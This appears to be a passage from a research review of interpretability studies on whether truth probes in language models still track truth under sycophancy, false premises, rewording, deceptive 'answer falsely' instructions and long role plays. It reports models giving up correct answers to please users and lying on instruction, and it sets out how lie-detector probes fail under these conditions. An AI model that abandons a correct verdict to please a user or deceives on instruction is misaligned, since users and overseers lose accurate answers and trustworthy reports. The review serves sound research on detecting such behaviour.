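Whether the correct verdict survives may also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to tell replies that gave in to the user from replies that held firm, in conversations about either facts or opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on one type of conversation reached an AUROC of 0.87–0.91 on the other, but in Llama 3.1 8B it reached only 0.61–0.70. Opinions have no correct verdict to override, so the weaker transfer in Llama might mean that it overrides one when it gives in on a fact, while Gemma does not. However,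 the probes read the end of the finished conversation, so they could be detecting differences in how the replies were written.

### A readable answer behind a false premise

All the evidence so far involves a user or an authority who states a belief. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied questions that presuppose a falsehood. They tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English, with Italian prompts about 25 facts. For each fact, they framed the same falsehood in five ways. One of the presupposing questions was how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has.

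They used a Jacobian lens to look for the true answer. This resembles the logit lens, but first applies a matrix that estimates how a change at the chosen layer would carry through to the end of the model. They counted the true answer as readable if it ranked in the top ten of the vocabulary's 51,200 tokens anywhere in layers 19–29 of 32.

| Framing of the falsehood | Errors on 25 facts | Errors with the true answer readable |
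|---|---|---|
| Presupposed by the question | 18 | 18 |
| Attributed to a made-up source | 3 | 1 |
| Presented as the consensus | 4 | 2 |
| Stated as a false premise | 3 | 3 |
| Put as a leading question | 1 | 1 |

The model accepted 18 of the 25 presupposed falsehoods, and the true answer was readable in all 18. Across all framings, it was readable in 25 of the 29 errors.

The difference between framings is hard to interpret because the presupposing prompts often ask a different question from the others, although Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical across framings. For example, a model can answer a question about population without naming the capital of France, whereas the other framings end by asking for the truth. The high error count may therefore reflect what the prompts asked for as well as how they presented the falsehood. Four of the 29 errors also came from a single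 fact whose premise isn't really false. Its presupposing prompt asks how much blood the liver filters each day, and the expected correction is "kidneys", but the liver filters blood too.

More importantly, a readable true answer doesn't show that the model has judged the claim false. The words "capital of France" would make "Paris" more active whether or not the model had detected an error in "London". Davide and Collovà report that, for a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens showed the names of competing painters in an early layer. The true answer was the lens's top token in only 5 of the 25 readable cases, although it was among the top five tokens in 20.

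They tested whether the model could use the true answer by removing the false name's direction from the activations at every token in layers 19–29. Two annotators, who did not know which intervention had produced each reply, judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 replies and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. In at least those 11 cases, then, the model had the true answer in a form it could use in its reply. But the edit also weakened the false name at the tokens that stated the premise, so with "London" gone, the model may have been answering something closer to a question about the capital of France.

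In the same study, Davide and Collovà trained a truth probe on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, using the same five framings with true and false premises. It was most accurate at layer 10, with 77% in cross-validation. On the 29 errors, the probe detected the false premise 18 times at layer 10 and 14 times at layer 28. On 20 prompts with true premises, it raised 4 false alarms at layer 10 and 5 at layer 28. The lens found the true answer in 25 of the same 29 errors, so the answer can be readable even when the probe misses the false premise. However, the lens has no false-alarm rate for comparison, because it produces a ranking and not a decision.

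Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 replies, and the paper concludes that the probe had found information with no causal role in the model's answers. Removal is a weak test of that conclusion, because if the direction did represent the premise as false, removing it would make corrections less likely. A better test would strengthen the direction and check whether corrections became more frequent.

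### Weakening one weight matrix

Noël's edit to a feed-forward layer offers a different kind of evidence, because it changes the model's weights instead of reading its activations. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u, with strength σ. The parts are ordered by strength, and a matrix with one dominant part acts mainly along a single pair of directions. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël weakened the dominant part of one such matrix in eleven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. This reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points in ten of them. The exception was Mistral 7B v0.3, where sycophancy was spread over many parts of the matrix, as Noël had predicted from the weights before testing the model's behaviour. Strengthening the dominant part raised sycophancy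 by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

Editing one layer does not change anything in earlier layers while the model reads the prompt. If the model then gives the correct answer, the information needed for that answer must have survived the opinion up to the edited layer. The model may still not have reached the correct verdict by that point, because later layers have access to the question's tokens and could work out the verdict from them.

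The edits could also have reduced sycophancy by making the models more likely to contradict users in general. Noël measured how often models picked the user's answer in a forced choice, and a more contrary model would pick it less often even if it didn't recognise the error. Testing the edited models on users who were right would distinguish between these explanations. Strong edits also affected other abilities, although Noël found a setting in Gemma 4 E2B that both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

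### The questions that studies leave out

Most experiments on whether a correct verdict survives inside the model keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise there is no correct verdict for an opinion in the prompt to displace. But excluding the other questions makes the problem of surviving verdicts look more representative of a verifier's work than it is.

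Genadi and colleagues provide the figures to show this. They challenged Gemma 3 4B on its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Before the challenge | After the challenge | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 31% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 21% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 11% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 36% |

After the challenge, 57% of the answers were wrong, but only 21 of those 57 points came from answers that had been correct. The usual analysis leaves out the other 36 points, nearly two-thirds of the errors, because those answers weren't correct before the challenge either. A probe might still detect some of these errors, because a model can represent a fact that it fails to state. But even if the correct verdict survived every time the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, that would not show whether the model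 also represents it in the other cases.

Some studies require much more than a single correct answer before they include a question. Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions and kept only those for which the model chose the correct answer in all six rearrangements, three of the option letters and three of the option texts. This removes lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time without having a real verdict that it could lose. Sun and colleagues kept only questions that all four of their models answered correctly. Both filters leave facts that the models know unusually well, which are the most likely to survive an opinion.

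Another selection step biases the sample in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues analysed only questions on which an opinion changed the answer, and where several wrong options did so, they used the one with the strongest effect. A surviving verdict would be hardest to find in these cases. The two biases may not cancel out, so the survival rate in such a sample, whether high or low, cannot be generalised to all claims.

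Pandey does not describe filtering the prompts by what the models knew. This makes the prompts more like those a verifier would receive, but it also leaves ignorance as a possible explanation for the agreement in Gemma 2 2B.

### The missing direct test

The most direct way to find out whether a probe's truth value survives would be to train a truth probe on neutral claims and score it only on claims where framing had changed the model's verdict from right to wrong. No published study appears to have done exactly this. The closest experiments each differ in at least one respect:

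| Study | What the reading identifies | Training data | Scored only on errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Whether the user or statement is wrong | Wrong and right opinions | No | AUROC 0.61–0.85 |
| Joswin and colleagues | The correct option's letter | Neutral questions | Yes, on changed answers | About 5% accuracy in Gemma 2 9B after layer 28 |
| Davide and Collovà | Whether the premise is false | Framed prompts on other facts | Yes | 14–18 of 29 detected, with 4–5 false alarms in 20 |

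Joswin and colleagues came closest in design, but their probes identified answer letters rather than truth values, and may only have predicted the letter the model was about to give. Davide and Collovà measured whether a premise was false, but they trained their probe on the same five framings they tested it on, so its score doesn't show how a probe trained only on neutral claims would perform. Their 29 errors are also too few for a precise estimate.

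The direct test would need both false claims that the model had come to accept and true claims that it had come to reject, for example after a user expressed doubt. With only the false claims, a probe that labelled everything false would get a perfect score. The model's verdict is wrong on every claim in the full set, so a probe that tracked the verdict would have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked the truth would have an AUROC near 1.

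## How probes respond to new instructions, wording and context

When a truth probe fails on a prompt that contains a user's opinion, the opinion may be the cause, or the prompt may differ too much from the probe's training data. Testing probes on other prompt changes can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers have added neutral instructions, reworded the claim, put other statements before it, told the model to answer falsely, and asked about the claim after a long conversation.

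### Asking the model to judge the statement

Researchers train most truth probes on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," but a fact verifier would more naturally ask a question. Poulis and colleagues therefore trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. They did this at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report most of their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

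For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. But probes trained under different instructions had very similar directions, even when one instruction was "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" and the other was a longer yes-or-no question.

Two probes can point in different directions and both work, because true and false statements may differ in several ways. If true statements cluster around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1), a probe along the first axis and a probe along the second both separate them perfectly. The angle between two probes therefore isn't enough to show whether a probe trained on one kind of prompt will work on another. When Poulis and colleagues tested the bare-statement probes on the question prompts, AUROC for simple and negated facts fell sharply, but only at certain layers. Arithmetic probes lost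 less, with their largest drop at layer 12, where the probe for single-operation sums was already weak (AUROC about 0.65). Someone who chose a layer by its score on bare statements could easily pick one where the probe fails on question prompts.

The control experiments suggest that "Answer:" affects the directions more than the instruction does. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question left the directions close to those for bare statements. When "Answer:" stayed and "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." replaced the question, the directions differed from the bare-statement ones in most layers, though less than under a real instruction. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation where the model is about to reply instead of at the end of the statement. A neutral instruction in front of the claim has little effect at the claim's last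 token, which helps a verifier that reads the activation there.

Instructions can also help probes generalize. At layer 25 of Llama, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 on bare statements and 1.0 with the instructions. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, instructions instead improved how well probes trained on counting tasks transferred to simple facts.

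### Claims that take several steps to check

No instruction fixed the probes' poor performance on claims that require a running count or an intermediate result. One task used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city statements. The two-city version needs no counting, because "exactly 2" means both. Performance dropped with three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

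Arithmetic followed the same pattern. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums. Even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new examples of the same kind with the prompt "Is the following correct?"

Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so a low score may mean that the model never computed the truth value. The value could also be stored at another token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either way, a verifier that uses a single linear probe on the final token should be limited to facts that the model can recall directly.

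### Rewording the claim

Most studies of robustness train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead altered the statements and trained new probes on the altered text. If a new probe also does worse, the model's representations must separate true from false less clearly, at least at the layer tested, because the probe's training and test data match.

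The alterations included one to five typos, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In a check of this measure on OLMo, a model with public training data, versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

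The study covered ten models, four datasets and more than 2,000 probes. It compared a linear probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and P(True), an output-based measure of the probability that the model labels a statement correct when given six worked examples. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, all three began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B and declined as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True), so in this model unfamiliar wording reduced the performance of P(True) more than that of the two activation-based probes.

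The slopes are hard to compare across models. Haller and colleagues describe them as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1, and Llama 3.1 70B has a slope of −5.30 on MMLU. That model also looks the least robust on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, at −1.53, while Gemma 3 4B looks the most robust, at −0.07. This need not mean that larger models are more brittle, because Haller and colleagues tried the same six layers (16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last) in every model except one very small one. In the 80-layer Llama 70B, this skips everything between layer 28 and the last eight or so. A flat slope can also mislead. Gemma 3 4B's linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, probably because it had learned nothing in the first place.

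Results also varied by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neural network's readings on sociology and marketing held up well, while those on high-school world history and US history deteriorated quickly. World history questions tend to be long, and the topics with the longest questions were generally fragile. Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly did not make the readings more robust. AUROC was higher on that subset, but the slope was steeper, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set.

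The French and Spanish translations had barely higher perplexity than the English originals, but they lowered the probes' performance more than that small difference predicted. Negation did not lower the performance of the newly trained probes, which supports the view that the earlier failures on negated sentences came from the choice of training statements.

A probe may do much worse on unfamiliar wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. A direction that reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions scored 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases. But swapping a few words lowered the score as much as translating the question into another language and back, which is odd if distance from the original wording caused the drop. The models are also unusual,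 so the result is more useful as a warning about near-perfect scores than as an estimate for ordinary truth probes.

A stated opinion usually doesn't change the claim's wording, so rewording matters less for that kind of framing. It matters more for presuppositions, because the claim may never appear as a sentence. A question about other monuments near the Sphinx on the east bank, for example, only assumes that the Sphinx is on the east bank, so a probe trained on plain statements has no obvious final token to read.

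### Adding premises before the claim

Other text in the prompt can bear on whether a claim is true, so a change in a probe's output when the context changes isn't necessarily an error. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish appropriate changes from inappropriate ones. One of their examples pairs the claim "In New York, days are shortest in December" with the premise that December falls in New York's winter. The prompt calls the premise either correct or incorrect. Two other versions replace the premise, one with random characters and the other with an unrelated statement.

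They distinguish three things that a probe might be reading:

- a prior belief, which ignores the premise
- a conditional belief, which takes whatever the prompt says about the premise as true
- a marginal belief, which weighs the premise by the model's own view of it

The premise effect (PE) is the claim's probability after a premise described as correct, minus its probability alone. Four error scores divide unwanted changes in probability by PE. The last column uses invented probabilities: 0.50 for the claim alone, 0.80 after a supporting premise described as correct, 0.59 after the same premise described as incorrect, 0.65 after random characters and 0.41 after an unrelated statement. PE is therefore 0.30.

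| Score | Formula | What it penalises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | abs(p after random characters − p alone) / abs(PE) | Reacting to gibberish | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 |
| E2 | abs(p after unrelated statement − p alone) / abs(PE) | Reacting to irrelevant facts | 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3 |
| E3 | max[(p after "incorrect" − p alone) / PE, 0] | Moving the same way whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise | 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3 |
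| E4 | abs(p after "incorrect" − p after "correct") / abs(PE) | Depending on what the prompt says about the premise | 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7 |

E1 and E2 should both be 0. E3 and E4 trade off against each other, because a conditional belief has a low E3 and a high E4, while a marginal belief has a high E3 and a low E4. Schouten and colleagues consider both kinds of belief legitimate.

They tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. These are the results for logistic regression probes on school science questions in the smaller Llama, at the most accurate layer:

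| | Trained on claims alone | Trained on claims with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability, supporting premise called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Average probability, contradicting premise called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| E1, random characters | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| E2, unrelated statement | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| E3 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| E4 | 1.36 | 1.16 |

Both probes' scores moved in the right direction when the premise was relevant. But for the probe trained on claims alone, random characters had about as large an effect as a real premise. Training with premises roughly halved that. An E1 of 1 means that a shift in the probe's score can't by itself show that the model used the context's meaning. Because the error scores ignore direction, it doesn't mean that random characters made every claim look truer or made the probe's verdicts wrong.

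Premises affected a probe's reading at every layer where the probe did better than chance. The model also seems to use these directions when it combines statements. When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for an affirmed premise towards "false", the probability they read for a following claim that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, looked at the geometry of context in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they had the model begin one reply in support and one against, labelled the two true and false, and took the difference between the activations:

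v = a(true reply) − a(false reply)

The angle between v with context and v without it was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle of the model, around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. In three of the four models, the angle grew again in later layers. Context that contradicted what the model had learned turned v further than context that agreed with it.

However, these angles show only how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and opposing it. This is a weaker result than a change in the truth direction, because the label decides only which of the two replies comes first in the subtraction. Reversing the label would reverse v both with and without context, so the angle would stay the same.

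### Why a user's opinion is a harder case

When a user says "I believe the Sphinx stands east of the Nile", the premise and the claim are the same sentence. A probe that read conditional belief would take the premise as given and have to move all the way to "true", whereas one that read marginal belief would hardly move if the model represented the premise as false. A fact verifier needs the marginal belief, but E4 was above 1 for both probes in the table, so their outputs depended heavily on how the prompt presented a premise.

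Instruction tuning seems to make this worse. In OLMo's later layers, the tuned version depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct than the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. Of their results, this is the closest to the effect of a user's stated belief.

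Even an ideal verifier might move a little, because people endorse true claims more often than false ones. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × P(user endorses the claim | true) / P(user endorses the claim | false)

Suppose users endorse true claims three times as often as false ones. If the model gives the Sphinx claim a 2% chance of being true, a user's endorsement should raise this to about 6%. For an obscure claim that starts at 50%, the endorsement should raise the probability to 75%. A 25-point rise would be reasonable for that claim but a serious error for a familiar one like the Sphinx claim. To judge whether a probe's output has moved too far, researchers need to know how confident the model was under the neutral prompt.

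### Instructions to answer falsely

An instruction to lie provides no evidence about the claim, so it should not change the truth reading. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the prompt cast the model as a dishonest assistant and told it to assess each statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 98% to 16%. The paper says all its models readily followed the instruction, but Mistral 7B still answered 92% of these statements correctly.

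Long and colleagues trained probes on the two models that followed instructions, using the last token before the reply. The probes predicted the instructed answer well under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. They did best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer from this that the factual signal persists and that later layers switch the answer.

The probes can't establish that much. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth:

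instructed answer = 1 − truth

A probe for one is therefore a probe for the other with its sign reversed. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether a direction learned from neutral prompts still works under deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies the same ambiguity in any training data where the model always complies, and adds that a probe fitted to such data can fail even when the truth is still linearly readable.

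Their second measurement has a related weakness. They compared average sparse autoencoder features under truthful and deceptive instructions and found the largest differences around layers 10–16 in Llama. The averages barely differed between neutral and truthful instructions. But each average combines true and false statements, so if the two groups had swapped activations, an average over equal numbers of each would have stayed the same. The differences show that the instruction affects the model's features, but they provide little evidence about whether its truth representation flips.

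Lampinen and colleagues did test a direction learned from neutral prompts. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied both possible replies, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised the direction's performance as

margin = Σ [ score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer ]

With nothing else in the chat, the margin was positive. The researchers then added a short exchange that declared it "opposite day" and gave wrong answers to two questions. By the end, the margin was negative, so the direction scored the non-factual answers as more factual. Qwen3 14B showed a similar but noisier reversal.

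The remedy was to add opposite-day prompts, labelled with the real truth, to the training data. The expected answer in these prompts differs from the truth, so the probe has to learn to distinguish the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a probe tested on a persona that contradicts known facts. A standard truth probe scored 0.628 there, close to chance. Reading it at the end of the turn, instead of at the statement's last token, raised the score to 0.900, and a version with chat formatting and forced-opposite training examples reached 0.981. On a separate test for probes that follow compliance instead of truth, the standard probe scored 0.070 and the version with forced-opposite examples scored 1.000. Reading the standard probe at the end of the turn raised its score only to 0.164, so changing the token didn't fix the confusion between truth and obedience.

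### Long conversations

Training on opposite-day prompts did not protect the probe from a longer role play. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw on the topic of a conversation, described earlier for chakras, came from a direction that already included this training. Gemma's own answers changed along with it:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After a conversation on consciousness | After a conversation on chakras |
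|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

Several follow-up experiments suggest that the direction reflects the role the model is playing. When a script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the representation switched with the speaker. Replaying a script written by another system changed the representation about as much as a conversation with Gemma did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed it very little. Fiction labelled as fiction seems to disrupt a probe much less than a conversation in which the model has apparently committed to a view.

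Lampinen and colleagues added a final turn in which the user asked for a review of the chakra conversation and the model criticised its earlier replies. This correction raised the margin on chakra questions, but not enough to make it positive. The margin on general facts unexpectedly shrank, even though the model still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion, and barely visible at 4 billion. The smallest model may handle long contexts poorly, but the trend is a reason for caution about robustness results from small models. The evidence also comes from only a few conversations, and questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answers. The chakra results are more relevant to fact verification.

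Probes can also fail in conversations that involve no role play. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on scripted chats with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. The probes did well when the chat ended with the assistant's true or false statement, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. Training on short chats instead of statements didn't help.

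Ending every chat with the same phrase asking the model to look for lies removed much of the problem. A phrase asking it to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from having a consistent ending. The method isn't ready to use on single claims, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each topic and chat format. A verifier that knows where the claim ends can read the probe there instead.

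### Which changes do the most damage

The studies use different models and measures, so they support only a rough ranking. The table starts with the most damaging change.

| Change | Effect on the probe | Resemblance to a user's stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Long role play about the claim's topic | Reversed, despite opposite-day training | Moderate: the conversation promotes a false view, but the model also joins in |
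| Instruction to answer falsely | Reversed, but repairable with suitable training data | Low: the user openly asks for a wrong answer |
| Small talk after the claim | Poor transfer when reading the last token | Low: only the position is similar |
| Premises before the claim | Moves with relevant and irrelevant text | High: the prompt asserts something as true |
| Rewording | Gradual loss, even with retraining | Low, except for presuppositions |
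| Neutral request to judge the claim | Sharp drops at some layers | Low: it favours neither answer |

Premises are the closest match, and with them the probe's readings shifted without fully reversing. But Schouten and colleagues tested older models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none of their premises simply repeated the claim as someone's opinion. A user who repeats a false belief over many turns may create a context closer to Lampinen and colleagues' role plays, especially once the model starts to agree.

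## Why probes trained on plain facts miss sycophantic answers

The simplest way to build a probe-based verifier is to train a truth probe on plain statements and use it on any prompt. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that such probes transfer well between very different kinds of statement but do little better than guessing on sycophantic answers. This is the most direct evidence against the simple approach. The result conflicts with Pandey's finding that a probe for wrong opinions transfers to plain statements with an AUROC of 0.83–0.85, largely because the two studies counted different things as sycophantic examples.

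### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth:

| Type | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
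| Ethical | A correct verdict on a described action | The opposite verdict |

The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 600 true and 600 false claims for each of the first four types, then removed poor ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Each claim appeared as the assistant's reply, usually to "Please tell me a fact", and the probe's input was the average activation over that reply. In the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, they used layer 33 of 80 because it gave the best transfer between the five types.

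The sycophantic set used multiple-choice questions from MMLU's science, medicine and engineering subjects. The model first answered each question with no context. Suppose it answered A. It then received the same question from a user who described their expertise and said they believed the answer was D. If the model switched to D, its reply counted as a lie. The matching honest example had the same question and user, except that the user named A and the model answered A.

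The model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, so a probe trained on this set can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

A further set tested "expectation-inverted lying". The prompt told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement followed. Because the user expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as the lie.

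| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set, new examples | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional claims | Empirical claims | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional claims | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

Three earlier probe designs, including those of Burns and colleagues and of Marks and Tegmark, also failed on both kinds of lie. But a single probe trained on all the sets together roughly matched the best probe for each set. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work for only one type.

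The expectation-inverted scores mean something different for a fact verifier than for a lie detector. A probe that read literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on that set, because its labels are reversed. The plain-fact probes' score of 0.55 shows that they no longer tracked literal truth under the instruction. To fit the reversed labels, the joint probe must give false statements the "honest" score whenever the prompt has asked for dishonesty, which would make it a bad fact verifier on those prompts.

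### When two directions agree

Ying and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the probes' directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension of the activations equally. But Llama 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and the researchers estimate that their data effectively varied along fewer than 100. Two probes can point in different directions along the thousands of dimensions where nothing happens and still classify every statement the same way. The researchers therefore used a Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the data vary:

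cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb) )

Here a and b are the two probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Removing Σ gives the ordinary cosine. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them, and a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because most of the variation in both probes' outputs comes from the first axis.

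Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset performed on the other (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. If one probe is nearly perfect on the test set, the other will do well to the extent that its scores rise and fall with the first one's, which makes the fit less surprising. The measure shows that plain-fact and sycophancy probes score the same examples differently, but it doesn't explain why. It also can't predict performance on a new framing without a probe already trained on that framing.

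### What joint training recovers

The joint probe's success does not establish that plain falsehoods and sycophantic answers share a representation. Suppose true and false statements differ only along one axis, and honest and sycophantic answers differ only along another. A probe pointing diagonally between the two axes would still separate both pairs perfectly.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They tried to separate general directions from specific ones by training a probe on all the sets, removing its direction from the activations, training another, and repeating. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the set, and the next four also did well on every set. After removing these and other shared directions, they could still train probes that worked on one set and were close to chance on the others. So there are directions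 specific to each type, but the general ones could still be combinations of specific ones.

A steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B somewhat supports that reading. The researchers added different truth directions to the model and measured how much it preferred the right answer over a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Type-specific directions increased the log-probability gap between the two answers by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and testing only factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

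If the joint direction is a combination, it covers the framings in the training data, but there is no reason to expect a verifier that uses it to work on a new one.

### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they came from. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic.

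The comparison between base and chat scores has some weaknesses. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily, so it depends partly on how they fitted the probes. The sycophantic examples are also the models' own answers, which implies that the researchers built a separate set for each model. If so, the base and chat scores come from different questions.

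The behavioural side of the explanation is poorly supported for facts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after every training stage in three models whose developers published the intermediate versions. The factual columns show how often pushback turned a correct answer to a maths or medical question into a wrong one. The opinion columns show how often the model sided with the user's stated view, where 50% is neutral. "Tuned" means after supervised training on example replies, before any training on human preferences.

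| Model | Factual: base | Factual: tuned | Factual: final | Opinion: base | Opinion: tuned | Opinion: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |

All three final models gave up correct answers less often than their base models. One of them, Tülu 3, starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which is also in the probe comparison. The base models' rates are rough because these models produce many malformed replies, but the final models show no increase in factual sycophancy that a shift in the geometry of truth could explain. Such a shift could still be related to the increase in agreement on opinions.

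### Is the truth value lost?

Several features of the sycophantic set could have lowered the score to 0.55 even if the model still represented whether the claim was true. If the model no longer represented this, a plain-fact verifier could not work.

The sycophancy label records whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, which may have been wrong. Suppose the model was originally right on half the questions, and the user suggested one of the other three options at random. Honest replies would then be true 50% of the time, and sycophantic ones about 17% of the time, when the user named the right option. A probe that perfectly separated true replies from false ones would have an AUROC of only 0.67 for detecting sycophancy.

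This is not the main problem. Ying and colleagues also built a version that kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so changing its answer always meant giving a wrong one. The probes transferred to this version about as poorly.

Question difficulty is harder to dismiss. The questions include abstract algebra, econometrics and formal logic. Llama 70B gave in on only 8.5% of them, mostly where it had been less confident, so the examples over-represent questions it was unsure about. Keeping only correct answers doesn't fully solve this, because some will be lucky guesses. If the model never worked out whether A or D was correct, there is no truth value for a plain-fact probe to find. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes often fail when a claim takes several steps to check, even for sums the model might be able to do.

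Yet a probe trained on the sycophantic set scored above 0.95, so the model's internal state differs between sycophantic and honest replies. The probe may be detecting something other than truth. In the sycophantic runs, the user's answer conflicts with the one the model would have given, while in the honest runs the two match. A probe could learn to detect that conflict, or the lower confidence that probably comes with it. Neither would help much in checking a plain statement such as "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes", where no user has proposed an answer.

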